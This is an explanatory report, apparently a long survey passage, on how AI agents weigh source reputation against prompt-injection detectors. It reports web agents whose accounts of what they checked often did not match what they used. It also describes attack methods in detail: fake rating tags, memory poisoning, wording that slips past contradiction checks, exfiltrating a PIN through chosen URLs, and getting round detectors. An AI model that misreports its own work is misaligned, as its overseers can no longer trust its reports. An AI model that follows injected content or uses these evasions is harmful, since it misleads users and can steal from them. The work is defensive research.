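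The scoring favoured people who looked up the source. To get full marks on minimumwage.com, participants had to name the public relations firm, but they didn't have to find out whether higher wages raise food prices. The sites also hid more about themselves than most sites do. Closer reading might have worked better on honest sites.

The groups also differed in more than their reading habits. Wineburg told Stanford News (2017) that the sample was "the opposite of a random sample", because the researchers had recruited people they expected to be good at the tasks. Teaching people the method is a better test of whether it helps. *Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online course for college students, cites several earlier projects in which students became better at judging websites after learning fact-checkers' strategies in person.

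Looking up a source can also fail. One historian typed the name of minimumwage.com into a search engine with a misplaced space and got a page of results from the organisation they were investigating. An agent could fail in a similar way if it checks a shop's reputation by reading what the shop has published about itself.

### Giving language models a fact-check or a source warning

Agents don't reliably investigate the way the fact-checkers do. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested agents on 750 tasks in customer service, forum moderation and Wikipedia editing. In some, the obvious evidence pointed to the wrong decision and the truth was on another page. The agents did fairly well when the obvious evidence was right, but their performance collapsed when it was misleading. Their accounts of what they had checked often didn't match what they had used.

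Schlichtkrull's 2025 experiment gave models the results of the investigation instead of having them do it themselves. It tested 19 models on 60 invented scenarios, ten each about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each scenario, the model was helping a user with a task and found a misleading document. One document advertised a fictional cryptocurrency fund with steady returns of 8% to 12% a month. The model had to say yes or no to passing the information on to the user.

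Schlichtkrull then repeated the test, adding a sentence that refuted the document, a critical assessment of its source, or both. The table shows how often some of the models passed the document on.

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
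| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |
| Range across all 19 | 61.7–98.3% | 3.3–76.7% | 0–50% | 0–31.7% |

The source warning worked better than the fact-check for every model, perhaps partly because it casts doubt on the whole document. After reading a fact-check that nobody has recalled the rice cooker, an agent might still repeat the rest of the review, whereas a warning that the reviewer has invented recalls before gives the agent a reason to ignore the entire page.

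The two also worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. For GPT-4.1, the fact-check halved the rate and the source warning cut it to 28% of its original level. If those effects were independent, using both would leave 12.5%, but the actual figure was 6.7%. Across all 19 models, the same calculation gives an average of about 9%, but the actual figure was 5%.

Without help, the models did worst on charity fraud, relaying 189 of 190 fake appeals. They did best on finance and healthcare, where they still relayed 70% to 75%. Larger models were no safer, and in several families the smallest model was the least vulnerable.

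The instructions also mattered. Grok 3 passed along 91.7% of the documents when it had a one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant. It passed along 65.0% with the official instructions that its maker used on the social network X, which included advice not to trust sources blindly. When Schlichtkrull removed that advice and kept the rest, the rate rose only to 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from something else in the instructions.

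#### How far the result goes

Schlichtkrull wrote the fact-checks and warnings for the test, and all were correct, but a real agent would have to produce its own. He notes that the best automated fact-checking systems correctly judged about 60% to 65% of real claims. If an agent got a correct fact-check 62.5% of the time and the others had no effect, the average model would pass on about 57% of the documents instead of 39%. Source warnings would do equally well if the agent could get correct ones for just 42% of the bad sources. That makes source warnings look even better, but only if a good enough record exists.

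Such records are easier to compile for some sources than for others. *MEDIAREF* (2026), a public store of material for background checks on media outlets, uses searches on topics such as an outlet's ownership, funding, failed fact-checks and retracted articles. These searches suit a newspaper, but most of them would find nothing about a kitchen shop that opened last month or a forum poster with one comment.

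The experiment doesn't show what an agent should do when it finds no information about a source. Schlichtkrull tested warnings that gave specific reasons to distrust a source, but not a warning that the source was merely unknown. Models may treat an unknown source like one they have reason to distrust. In an example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3 rated one website's credibility as low because it couldn't find any information about the site. It rated two others as medium after wrongly guessing from their names what kind of sites they were. SNARE's high false alarm rate for new senders is a good reason not to reject sources merely because they lack a record.

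Nobody in the experiment tried to manipulate the source warnings either. An attacker who can buy good ratings or take over a respected domain could suppress a warning, or create a false one about a competitor, so the comparison applies only when the reputation data is sound. A fair test would give attackers the same budget to corrupt the reputation data as to corrupt the fact-checks.

The biggest gap is that all 60 documents were misleading. A model that always answered no would get a perfect score, and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.0% with a source warning might mean only that it refuses anything with a warning. The prompt also introduced the extra material with the word "However" and labelled the warning "SOURCE WARNING", which made the expected answer fairly obvious. To rule out automatic refusal, Schlichtkrull would have had to include honest documents, some with mistaken warnings.

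Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The closest equivalent is SearchGEO, in which Chen and colleagues planted fake pages in search results. Claude Sonnet 4 relayed 61.7% of Schlichtkrull's documents, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a fake product in SearchGEO. Some of that difference may be real progress, but SearchGEO's fakes had to compete with genuine results, and an attack counted as a success only if the model recommended the product. SearchGEO also didn't include warnings about particular sources, so it can't show whether such warnings still work better than fact-checks.

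### What suspicion does to honest information

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) included the honest documents that Schlichtkrull left out. They wrote 196 false notices asking for things like a password, a payment or a schedule change, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user request and simulated tools for acting on it. In another version, the models got a general warning first.

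| Model | Acted on false notices: no warning → warning | Acted on genuine notices: no warning → warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |

The warning stopped Gemini 3.6 Flash from doing almost half of the legitimate tasks it had previously done. If the researchers had tested only false notices, its result would have looked like a great success. If ten of every 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent about two harmful actions and about 406 legitimate ones. For Gemma 2 27B, it would prevent two harmful actions and about 69 legitimate ones, a much better tradeoff but still a poor one unless the harmful actions are very damaging.

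A general warning makes a model treat every input as suspect, whereas a warning about sources can be limited to those with a bad record. The source warning should therefore lead the model to block fewer honest sources, though how many fewer depends on how often the records are wrong. Kanaan and colleagues didn't test this.

The researchers did find that models often act on notices they distrust. Without a warning, the models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower. Asking for a rating still made them more careful, and harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points when that step was left out. Schlichtkrull's models only had to say whether they would pass a document on, so his results may not predict what an agent with a payment tool would do.

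#### When the truth comes from an untrusted source

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested content screening and ranking by source in one system, Aegis, which stores an agent's memories from earlier sessions and retrieves relevant ones later. He added 360 plain false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists on the user's Spotify account. They made up only 1.2% of the memories, but the agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

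The content filter caught 83% of the indirect prompt injections in another test, but it stopped none of the 360 false statements, which contained no instructions.

Aegis also ranks memories by where they came from. Leaving out some other terms, the score is

$$\text{score} = w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_t \times \text{trust}$$

where similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for material from the web or other untrusted channels. A false memory from the web can therefore outrank a true one from the user if its advantage in similarity is more than

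$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

With the system's original weights, $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, the limit is 0.175. The false statements used the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the ranking made no real difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the limit to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%.

Source ranking clearly beat content screening here, but the new weights had a serious side effect. Karunanidhi ran another test with no false statements, where the memories containing the true answers came from an untrusted channel. The agent answered 85.8% of the questions correctly without source ranking, but only 4.2% correctly with the new weights, because the ranking excluded every memory that contained an answer. It rarely made anything up, though, and said it didn't know in 96% of its answers.

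Aegis treats everything from the web as equally untrusted, so it can't reward a website for a good record. A proper reputation score could, but a truthful forum poster with no history would still be at a disadvantage. If the only report of the rice cooker's leaky lid comes from such a person, an agent that ranks sources this strictly will never see it. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of retrieved memories from untrusted channels while reserving some places for them, but he hasn't built or tested this.

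## How should an agent combine the two?

Suppose an agent has two facts about a page before it uses it: how often pages from that kind of source have been hostile, and what a detector made of the text. Gmail's 2006 rules let an extreme reputation decide alone, while SpamAssassin's TxRep plugin averages a message's score with its sender's record. Probability theory has its own way to combine them, Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds (a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99):

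$$\text{odds that the page is hostile} = \text{odds given its source} \times \frac{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the detector gives this verdict on hostile pages than on harmless ones.

### A worked example with invented rates

Suppose 1 page in 100,000 is hostile on established domains and 1 in 100 on new ones, and the detector catches 90% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. All four rates are made up, although the first is close to what Khodayari and colleagues found, which was an injection on one page in 124,000. A flag multiplies the odds that a page is hostile by 0.90/0.01, or 90. An all-clear multiplies them by 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1.

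| Probability that the page is hostile | Before the verdict | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established domain | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.09% |
| New domain | 1% | 0.10% | 48% |

A detector's flag on a new domain is correct about half the time, but on an established domain the same detector raises about 1,100 false flags for every correct one.

The two middle cases are about equally risky. An unflagged page on a new domain has a 0.102% chance of being hostile, and a flagged page on an established domain has a 0.090% chance. An agent that relied only on the detector would block the flagged page, which is slightly safer, and open the unflagged one.

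### Reading a page without acting on it

How the agent should act on these probabilities depends on the possible gains and losses. Suppose that acting on a harmless page, for example by buying from it, gains the user $0.10 compared with the next best option, and that a hijacked purchase costs $1,000. By the same rule that sets a filter's blocking threshold, the agent should act only if the probability that the page is hostile is below 0.10/(0.10 + 1,000), or about 0.01%. Only the unflagged page on an established domain meets this threshold. Acting on the unflagged page on a new domain would risk an average loss of about $1.02 to gain $0.10.

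Reading can be much safer than acting. If the model that reads the page has no tools and none of the user's data, the worst result might be a misleading answer that costs the user $5. The limit is then about 2%, so the agent can read every page in the table except the flagged one on a new domain.

The lower cost applies only if the model that reads the page can't also pay. For example, a developer could have a second copy of the model, without tools, read the page and pass on only a price and the product's model number. The price could still be false, but it can't contain an instruction.

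Either of two changes would make it worthwhile to act on the unflagged page from the new domain. The detector could improve until it misses fewer than 1% of attacks instead of 10%, without raising more false alarms. Or the user could give the agent a prepaid card with less than $98 on it, which is much easier to arrange.

Using a single cost for all hostile pages is also crude. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found only tried to disrupt the agent, but 157 tried to make a system run a command, such as deleting a database table. A careful calculation would use a separate rate and cost for each kind of harm, though an attacker trying to rob shopping agents may write injections unlike any in that set.

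### The likelihood ratio changes with the text

The example used one likelihood ratio for every page. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested whether a single ratio fits real detectors. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model. This produced outputs known to be harmless, and Liu then planted injections in some of them. A third set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code with injections. Liu set each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on each set and measured how many attacks it caught.

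| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

With false alarms at 1%, each detection percentage is also the likelihood ratio of a flag. A flag from PIGuard multiplies the odds of an attack by 95 on BIPIA but only by 2 on AgentDojo. An all-clear on AgentDojo multiplies them by 0.99, so it is almost no evidence that an input is safe. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu concludes that detectors work on text that resembles their training data in form.

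False alarms vary as much as misses. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, including the message "Password updated", and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs, so a company has to measure these rates on the text its own agent reads.

The rates can also depend on the source. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that detectors scored harmless text as near-certain injections when it used computer security vocabulary. If a detector flags 30% of a security blog's harmless pages (another invented figure), a flag there multiplies the odds of an injection by 3 instead of 90.

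An agent that skips these measurements and uses the detector's own score as the probability of an attack will treat some real attacks as unusually safe, because detectors give those attacks very low scores. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines this danger.

### Attackers choose the source and test the text

The formula still works if the two signals are related, as long as both rates in the fraction come from pages with the same kind of source. But attackers can change those rates.

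An attacker with a copy of the detector can keep rewriting a page until it passes. If all attackers do this, the detector catches nothing, and passing it barely changes the odds that a page is hostile. An unflagged page on a new domain then has a 1% chance of being hostile, ten times the figure in the table.

If agents avoid new domains, attackers also have a reason to buy old ones or post on large sites. Attackers with the time and money to do that probably also test their wording, so attacks placed on established domains may be harder to detect than average. If the detector catches only 10% of them and the hostile share on those domains rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, an unflagged page there is hostile with probability 0.018%, which is above the limit for acting.

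A domain's overall rate of hostile text is also the wrong rate to use for a comment posted there. Suppose 1 in 100,000 pieces of text on a site is hostile, 1 in 200 comes from an account less than a day old, and nearly all the hostile pieces come from these new accounts. The rate for new accounts is then 1 in 500. An all-clear lowers it to 0.02%, which is still twice the limit. The site owner's own text is much safer than the site's average.

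### Estimating a source's reliability from its claims

So far, the source's record has come from outside the formula, but a program can also derive it from the content by comparing the source's claims with those of other sources. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried this on a large part of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They defined a source's accuracy as the probability that a fact it states is correct.

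The system first used 16 programs to extract simple facts from web pages, such as a person's nationality. It then had to judge the facts and the sources together, because how believable a fact was depended on the accuracy of the sources stating it, and the system judged that accuracy by their facts. It started by giving every source an accuracy of 0.8, worked out which facts were probably true, used those to re-estimate each source's accuracy, and repeated both steps.

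In a simplified version of the method, a source with accuracy $A$ gives the claims it supports a weight of

$$\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

where $n$ is the number of possible wrong answers. The weights of independent sources that agree are multiplied. Suppose two sites that are right half the time say a rice cooker holds 1.8 litres, and one that is right 95% of the time says 1.0 litre. With ten possible wrong answers, the first two have a combined weight of 10 × 10 = 100, and the third has a weight of 190. The nine sizes that nobody mentions have a weight of 1 each, so 1.0 litre is correct with probability 190/299, or 64%. One accurate source has outvoted two poor ones.

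The full method also had to allow for the extraction programs' mistakes, which were far more common than errors on the pages. In the paper's example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. Five programs of varying quality read these pages and two others that don't mention his nationality, and together they report each answer 12 times. Counting reports would give a tie, so the system estimates how reliable each program is, which lets it attribute errors to the bad programs rather than the pages.

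Dong and colleagues used 2.8 billion extracted facts to score 119 million pages for accuracy. Across 2,000 random sites, the scores had almost no relation to PageRank, a measure of popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. They also checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5, so the method could find good sources that a popularity ranking would miss.

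About 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five facts, so the system could pool pages from the same site when a page had too few. Pooling gives a score to pages that would otherwise have none, but it brings back the problem of judging a comment by the site that hosts it.

The researchers didn't test the system against people trying to fool it, and two of the weaknesses they list would help an attacker. The system couldn't detect copying between sites at that scale, so ten copies of one false claim would look like ten independent sources. A site could also earn a high score by stating trivial facts, as a site about Hindi films might by saying that each film is in Hindi. A dishonest shop could earn a high score by publishing thousands of correct product dimensions and then lie about a recall.

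*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) adapts the idea to language models. Its system answers the same test questions from each source's documents, takes a weighted vote, re-estimates each source's reliability from the results and repeats. With $N$ sources, the vote of a source with reliability $w$ has a weight of $Nw-1$. Among four sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.6 and a reliability of 0.2 gives −0.2, so the less reliable source's vote counts slightly against the answer it supports.

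### Keeping the documents that agree

An agent often has only ten search results and no long track record for any of them. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this case that uses a result's search rank as the sign of its reliability.

A language model first answers the user's question from each document alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, using the sources' ranking only to break ties. The language model writes its final answer from that set only. Suppose the user asks whether a rice cooker has been recalled. If the answers from results 1, 2 and 3 are no and those from results 4 and 5 are yes, the program keeps the first three. If result 3 doesn't mention recalls, the system drops it, which leaves two against two, and the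 program keeps results 1 and 2 because they rank higher.

The table shows the share of questions about recent news that each of two models answered correctly when one of ten documents contained a prompt injection and when none did.

| Model and method | No attack | Top result hostile | Tenth result hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no defence | 64% | 49% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 68% | 60% |
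| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Checking every possible set takes too long with 50 documents, so a second version draws small random samples and gives each document 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. The top result has about 175 times the weight of the fiftieth. A hostile document ended up in the final set for 61.4% of questions when it was at the top and 0.8% when it was at the bottom. The method therefore depends on the search engine to keep attackers out of the first few places, but both campaigns Zscaler found began by manipulating search rankings.

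Shen and colleagues also tried an attack on the contradiction check. If the true answer is A, a hostile document that says "A or B" doesn't contradict it. With this wording, the top-ranked document got into the final set 72.4% of the time. But the final answers were no less accurate, because the model usually answered A when the honest documents supported it.

Shen and colleagues' mathematical guarantee covers an attacker who controls at most a fifth of the documents, and it requires the honest documents to agree on the answer. It therefore suits questions with one right answer, such as a person's date of birth, better than decisions about what to buy. Suppose three planted pages recommend the same bad rice cooker, and seven honest reviewers split 2, 2, 2 and 1 among four good ones. If the checker treats different recommendations as contradictions, the three planted pages form the largest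 consistent set. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that questions with several valid answers are a problem, and suggest that a system could present each view or ask the user what they meant.

### Checking what each part of a response may say

On a food delivery app, a restaurant writes the tags on its own listing, such as "noodles", but the app calculates the star rating. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. A user wants mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. Honest Bowl has 4.5 stars and Attacker Noodles has 3.9, so the owner of Attacker Noodles adds a tag claiming a rating of 4.9. The tag contains no instruction, but if the agent believes it, ordering from Attacker Noodles appears to be what the user asked for.

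Three NVIDIA researchers built PIPES to screen a tool's response in four steps before it reaches the agent.

1. PIPES splits the response into units that each come from one source, such as a field in a listing, an email or a review.
2. It looks up who controls each unit and what kind of information that unit should contain. For listings with a stable format, a developer writes this down in advance. For emails and web pages, PIPES also uses the agent's recent history. If the agent opened the inbox to get a login code from GitHub, the useful email should contain a code and come from GitHub.
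3. A language model flags any unit that goes beyond its expected content or contradicts a more trusted source. In a restaurant listing, it can compare the tags with the numerical rating, whose format ordinary code has already checked.
4. The software removes the flagged units. A company could instead show a warning, block the whole response or ask the user.

Low trust in a source isn't enough reason to remove its text. A stranger's complaint about a leaky lid can stay, because people expect complaints in a product forum. Aegis's strict ranking, by contrast, shut out nearly everything from the web.

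Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on deliveries, travel bookings, GitHub work and other everyday tasks. An attacking model had up to ten tries at each attack and could see the agent's reasoning and PIPES's verdicts. PIPES cut the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the agent. The attacker succeeded in 167 of 195 cases without a defence and in 4 with PIPES. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the average fell from 21.6% to 1.1%.

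The agents did slightly better on harmless tasks with PIPES than without it (92.5% against 90.6% for Gemma). This gives PIPES a big advantage over some other defences. On one group of tasks, a rival defence called DRIFT limited the success rate of attacks on Gemma to 5.0%, but Gemma scored only 81.7% on harmless tasks, compared with 100% with PIPES.

PIPES doesn't check whether a statement is true. A restaurant's lie about its own ingredients can pass because that kind of information belongs in the field where it appears. The reviewer's invented recall might also pass, since reviews often mention recalls, unless a more trusted source in the same response contradicts it.

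The tests provide little evidence about such lies. In the 135 cases built from deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings, the researchers excluded any attack in which ordinary, permitted content could reasonably have caused the harmful action. This was a sensible way to isolate the problem they were studying, but it means the 2.3% mostly measures text that goes beyond its permitted role.

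PIPES requires someone to write a description of each tool, which the researchers did from documentation and a few harmless examples. Each attack they tested used only one part of one response, so the results don't cover an attacker who plants matching claims in several places. PIPES also depends on correct labels for who wrote what, which most web pages don't supply.

### Trust scores or fixed rules

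These designs use source information in two ways. A weighted trust score gives each source more or less weight, so strong evidence of one kind can make up for weakness in another. A fixed rule limits what a source's data is allowed to affect, however convincing the data is.

#### Weighted scores

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested one of the simplest scores, which multiplies how closely a document matches the question by a weight for its type of source. The weights ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A false user post with a match of 0.9 therefore scores 0.36, lower than the 0.475 for a peer-reviewed medical study with a match of only 0.5.

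On ten health questions, the share of hostile documents among the top five results fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two questions. That is a weak result, given that every hostile document in the test was accurately labeled, for example as "user-generated". If an attacker can fake the label and pass the same post off as peer-reviewed work, it scores 0.855.

*SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), proposes a score that also accounts for the action. The score is the product of the model's confidence, the consistency of its conclusions, trust in the data's source and trust in the tools the model plans to use, divided by the action's risk. A high score lets the agent act alone, a medium score leaves the decision to the user, and a low score blocks the action.

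Suppose a forum post has a source trust of 0.5, the model's confidence is 0.9, its consistency is 0.8, and the tools are fully trusted. The product of these values is 0.36, and an action's score is that product divided by the action's risk. Adding another rice cooker to the comparison has a risk of 0.2, so it scores 1.8. Paying a seller named in the post has a risk of 0.9, so it scores 0.4. With the survey's example threshold of 1.2, the agent can add the rice cooker but can't pay the seller.

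Trust can't exceed 1 in this system, so no action with a risk above 0.83 can reach 1.2. For these actions, the weighted score amounts to a fixed rule that the agent may never act alone.

The case for scores is that the web is too large and changes too often for lists. Shi and colleagues cite a count of more than 34,000 third-party tools in one marketplace, and argue that static allow-lists can't keep up. A score can change as a source's record grows, and it lets an agent rank a product safety regulator above a day-old account without banning either. But an attacker can raise some parts of a score by writing better text, as happened in the Aegis test, where false memories copied the questions' wording. A confident, consistent lie may also make the model more confident.

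#### Fixed rules

A fixed rule can limit what an attacker can do through outside data. CaMeL, a design from 2025, works out the agent's steps from trusted input before it handles any outside data, so a web page can't add a step. Another system, PACT, lets a web page supply the body of an email but never its recipient.

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) builds the labels into the language model. The application marks every token as coming from the developer, the model, the user or outside. As the model processes each token, it calculates a score that determines how much weight to give each earlier token, and the method adds a number to that score based on both tokens' labels. Adding −2, for example, multiplies an outside token's weight by about 0.14 before the model rescales all the weights. In the paper's tests, the attack success rate was close to zero, even for kinds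 of injection absent from training. The labels are fixed, but the model learns how to respond to them, so the defense is less certain than a rule that ordinary software enforces. It also treats the regulator and the forum poster alike, since both are outside sources.

Rules about origin fail when the task needs a value that only an untrusted source can supply. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to choose a software package from a public catalogue. Requiring the name to come from the user makes the task impossible, but allowing names from the catalogue also admits an attacker's package. The rice cooker's model name has the same problem.

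The attacker adds a false sentence to their own package's description, stating that a competing package is no longer under active development. When each description was labelled as its publisher's own words, the agent repeated the label but still chose the attacker's package in all 72 tests. With a valid digital signature attached, the attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 tests.

Louck and colleagues instead propose a rule that lets a publisher make claims about its own package, but about another package only if the catalogue has given it authority over that kind of claim. A language model finds the claims, and the software then applies the rule without checking whether they are true. When the software used the rule to choose which descriptions to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. The rule flagged 0.9% of 645 pairs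 of real packages and products.

The rule can't stop a publisher from lying about its own product. It also removes honest comparisons, such as the claim that a package runs faster than the one it replaces.

For shopping, the difficult part is deciding which sources have authority over which claims. Reviewers write about other people's products, so a rule that let sources speak only about themselves would exclude every review. A shop could treat customers as authorities on how well a rice cooker works, and only manufacturers and regulators as authorities on recalls. The agent would then ignore the reviewer's invented recall without having to judge whether it was true. It would also ignore a reviewer's true report of a recall made before the official notice appeared, unless the rule let such a claim prompt a search of the regulator's website.

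Fixed rules suit decisions with few legitimate sources. The delivery address and the spending limit should come from the user, and the agent should not change them because of evidence on a web page, however good that evidence is. But when the agent chooses between rice cookers, the useful evidence comes from many strangers of varying reliability, and a rule that admits them all still leaves the agent to decide how much weight to give each one.

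## What do browser agents on the market do?

Anthropic released Claude in Chrome, an extension for Google's browser, to all its paying users in August 2026. Google has built its own agent, Gemini, into Chrome. Both agents often work in accounts where the user is already logged in. Both companies use detectors, fixed rules about sites, and checks on what the agent is about to do. Neither describes a reputation score for websites like the one Gmail had for senders.

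### Lists of sites

As of November 2026, Claude in Chrome can't open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it asks the user before opening a financial site, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Early in 2026, Anthropic blocked it from banking sites entirely, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). Gemini also must ask before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones, as Nathan Parker of Google's Chrome security team describes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025).

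A bank is on such a list because a hijacked agent could do great harm there, even though the bank is honest. The confirmation stops a forum post from sending the agent to the user's bank account without the user knowing, but it doesn't help if the attack stays on sites that aren't on the list.

Chrome also scans pages with Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites, which is closer to judging a source by its record. Like SmartScreen, it is probably weak against pages that are harmless apart from an injection.

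Companies that use Claude in Chrome can set their own allow list of sites, and Anthropic recommends a restrictive one for organisations that handle sensitive data. If an organisation has turned on the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, Claude in Chrome is off by default. After an administrator turns it on, it still blocks every site until the administrator allows some or changes that default. An allow list suits an agent that works in three internal dashboards, but it doesn't protect the agent from a hostile comment inside one of them, or from a stranger who takes over an abandoned address that is still on the list.

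Anthropic advises ordinary users to start with trusted sites and avoid unfamiliar ones or those with content from unknown users. Taken literally, this advice rules out most online shops, since they publish customer reviews. Google uses several layers of defence to make attacks difficult and costly because, as Parker points out, an injection can appear in a user review or an embedded frame as well as on a malicious site.

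### Limits on what one task may touch

In Claude in Chrome's "Manually approve" mode, the agent first writes a plan that names the websites it wants to use. Once the user approves the plan, the agent can work on those sites but must ask before using any other. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of August 2026, also describes a setting that always allows actions on a particular site. Even on that site, the agent must ask before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants another service access.

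This approach relies on the user's judgement of the source. Like a list of approved domains, it would probably have stopped the refrigerator scam that Li and colleagues ran through Reddit. But the user may approve a lookalike domain, or approve everything out of habit. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research which found that people often failed to notice or act on security warnings, and that frequent requests for permission made them less careful.

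Google wants software to make more of these decisions. In Agent Origin Sets, the design Parker published in December 2025, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task. An origin is roughly a site's address, so shop.example and forum.example are different origins. The agent can read pages from the first list, and can also click and type on pages from the second. Someone shopping for a rice cooker might want the agent to read the review site and the forum but type only on the shop's site. If an advertisement comes from an origin on neither list, Chrome doesn't show it to the model.

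A separate component decides which origins are relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, so an injection can't make it add a site. However, a relevant site can still be fraudulent. A fake "warranty registration" site could easily seem relevant to buying a rice cooker, and a dishonest kitchen shop certainly would. Hostile reviews on the real shop's page also reach the agent, because they come from a permitted origin.

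Google had built only part of this design when Parker described it. The first version tracked only the list of origins where the agent could both read and act, and Google planned to adjust the rules after seeing how they affected real tasks.

#### Checking a link before opening it

An injected instruction can steal data by making the agent open a link. If the agent visits attacker.example/?pin=4821, the PIN appears in the attacker's server log. Chrome therefore lets the model open an address it wrote itself only if that address is already known and public. An address invented to carry a stolen PIN should fail this test.

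Chrome's check relies on the address's history, so an attacker might still be able to steal a four-digit PIN by publishing 40 pages in advance, one for each possible digit in each position, and telling the agent to open the four that match. This would work only if Chrome counted those pages as known and accepted the attacker's site as relevant to the task.

### Checks on pages and actions

All three companies that have published details of their detectors check pages for injections while the agent works. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, built the BrowseSafe classifiers that Zhang and colleagues describe. Chrome runs a classifier alongside the main model and blocks actions based on content that the classifier flags as an attack. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome uses detectors called probes to scan the text that each tool returns. When a probe finds a likely attack, the software tells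 Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, ask the user before acting.

Parker writes that Google's classifier "cannot flag everything" that might maliciously influence the model. So both Google and Anthropic also check the agent's actions. This check can catch an attack whose wording the classifier didn't recognise, as long as the attack makes the agent do something that doesn't fit the user's request.

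The two checks receive different inputs. Google's User Alignment Critic is a second model that receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so a page can't influence it directly. If it rejects an action, it gives the main model feedback for a new plan, and after repeated failures the agent can return the task to the user. Anthropic's check can receive the latest screenshot of the page, which gives it more information but may also contain the attacker's text. This check is on by default in the extension's newer side panel, and users can turn it off by choosing the "Skip all approvals" mode.

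An attack by content gets past both, because buying the second-best rice cooker after an invented recall still matches the user's request.

The agents are also supposed to leave the riskiest step to a person. Gemini tries to pause before completing a purchase or sending a message. Anthropic's permissions guide prohibits Claude from making purchases in any mode, but the company's November safety page leaves purchases off its list of prohibited actions and holds users responsible for any Claude makes. A user who completes the order can spot a wrong delivery address or an unexpected price, but probably can't spot a false claim that influenced the agent's choice.

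### Published attack rates

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a browser agent. The table combines its tests from November 2025 and August 2026.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Not given | 0% |
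| August 2026 | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

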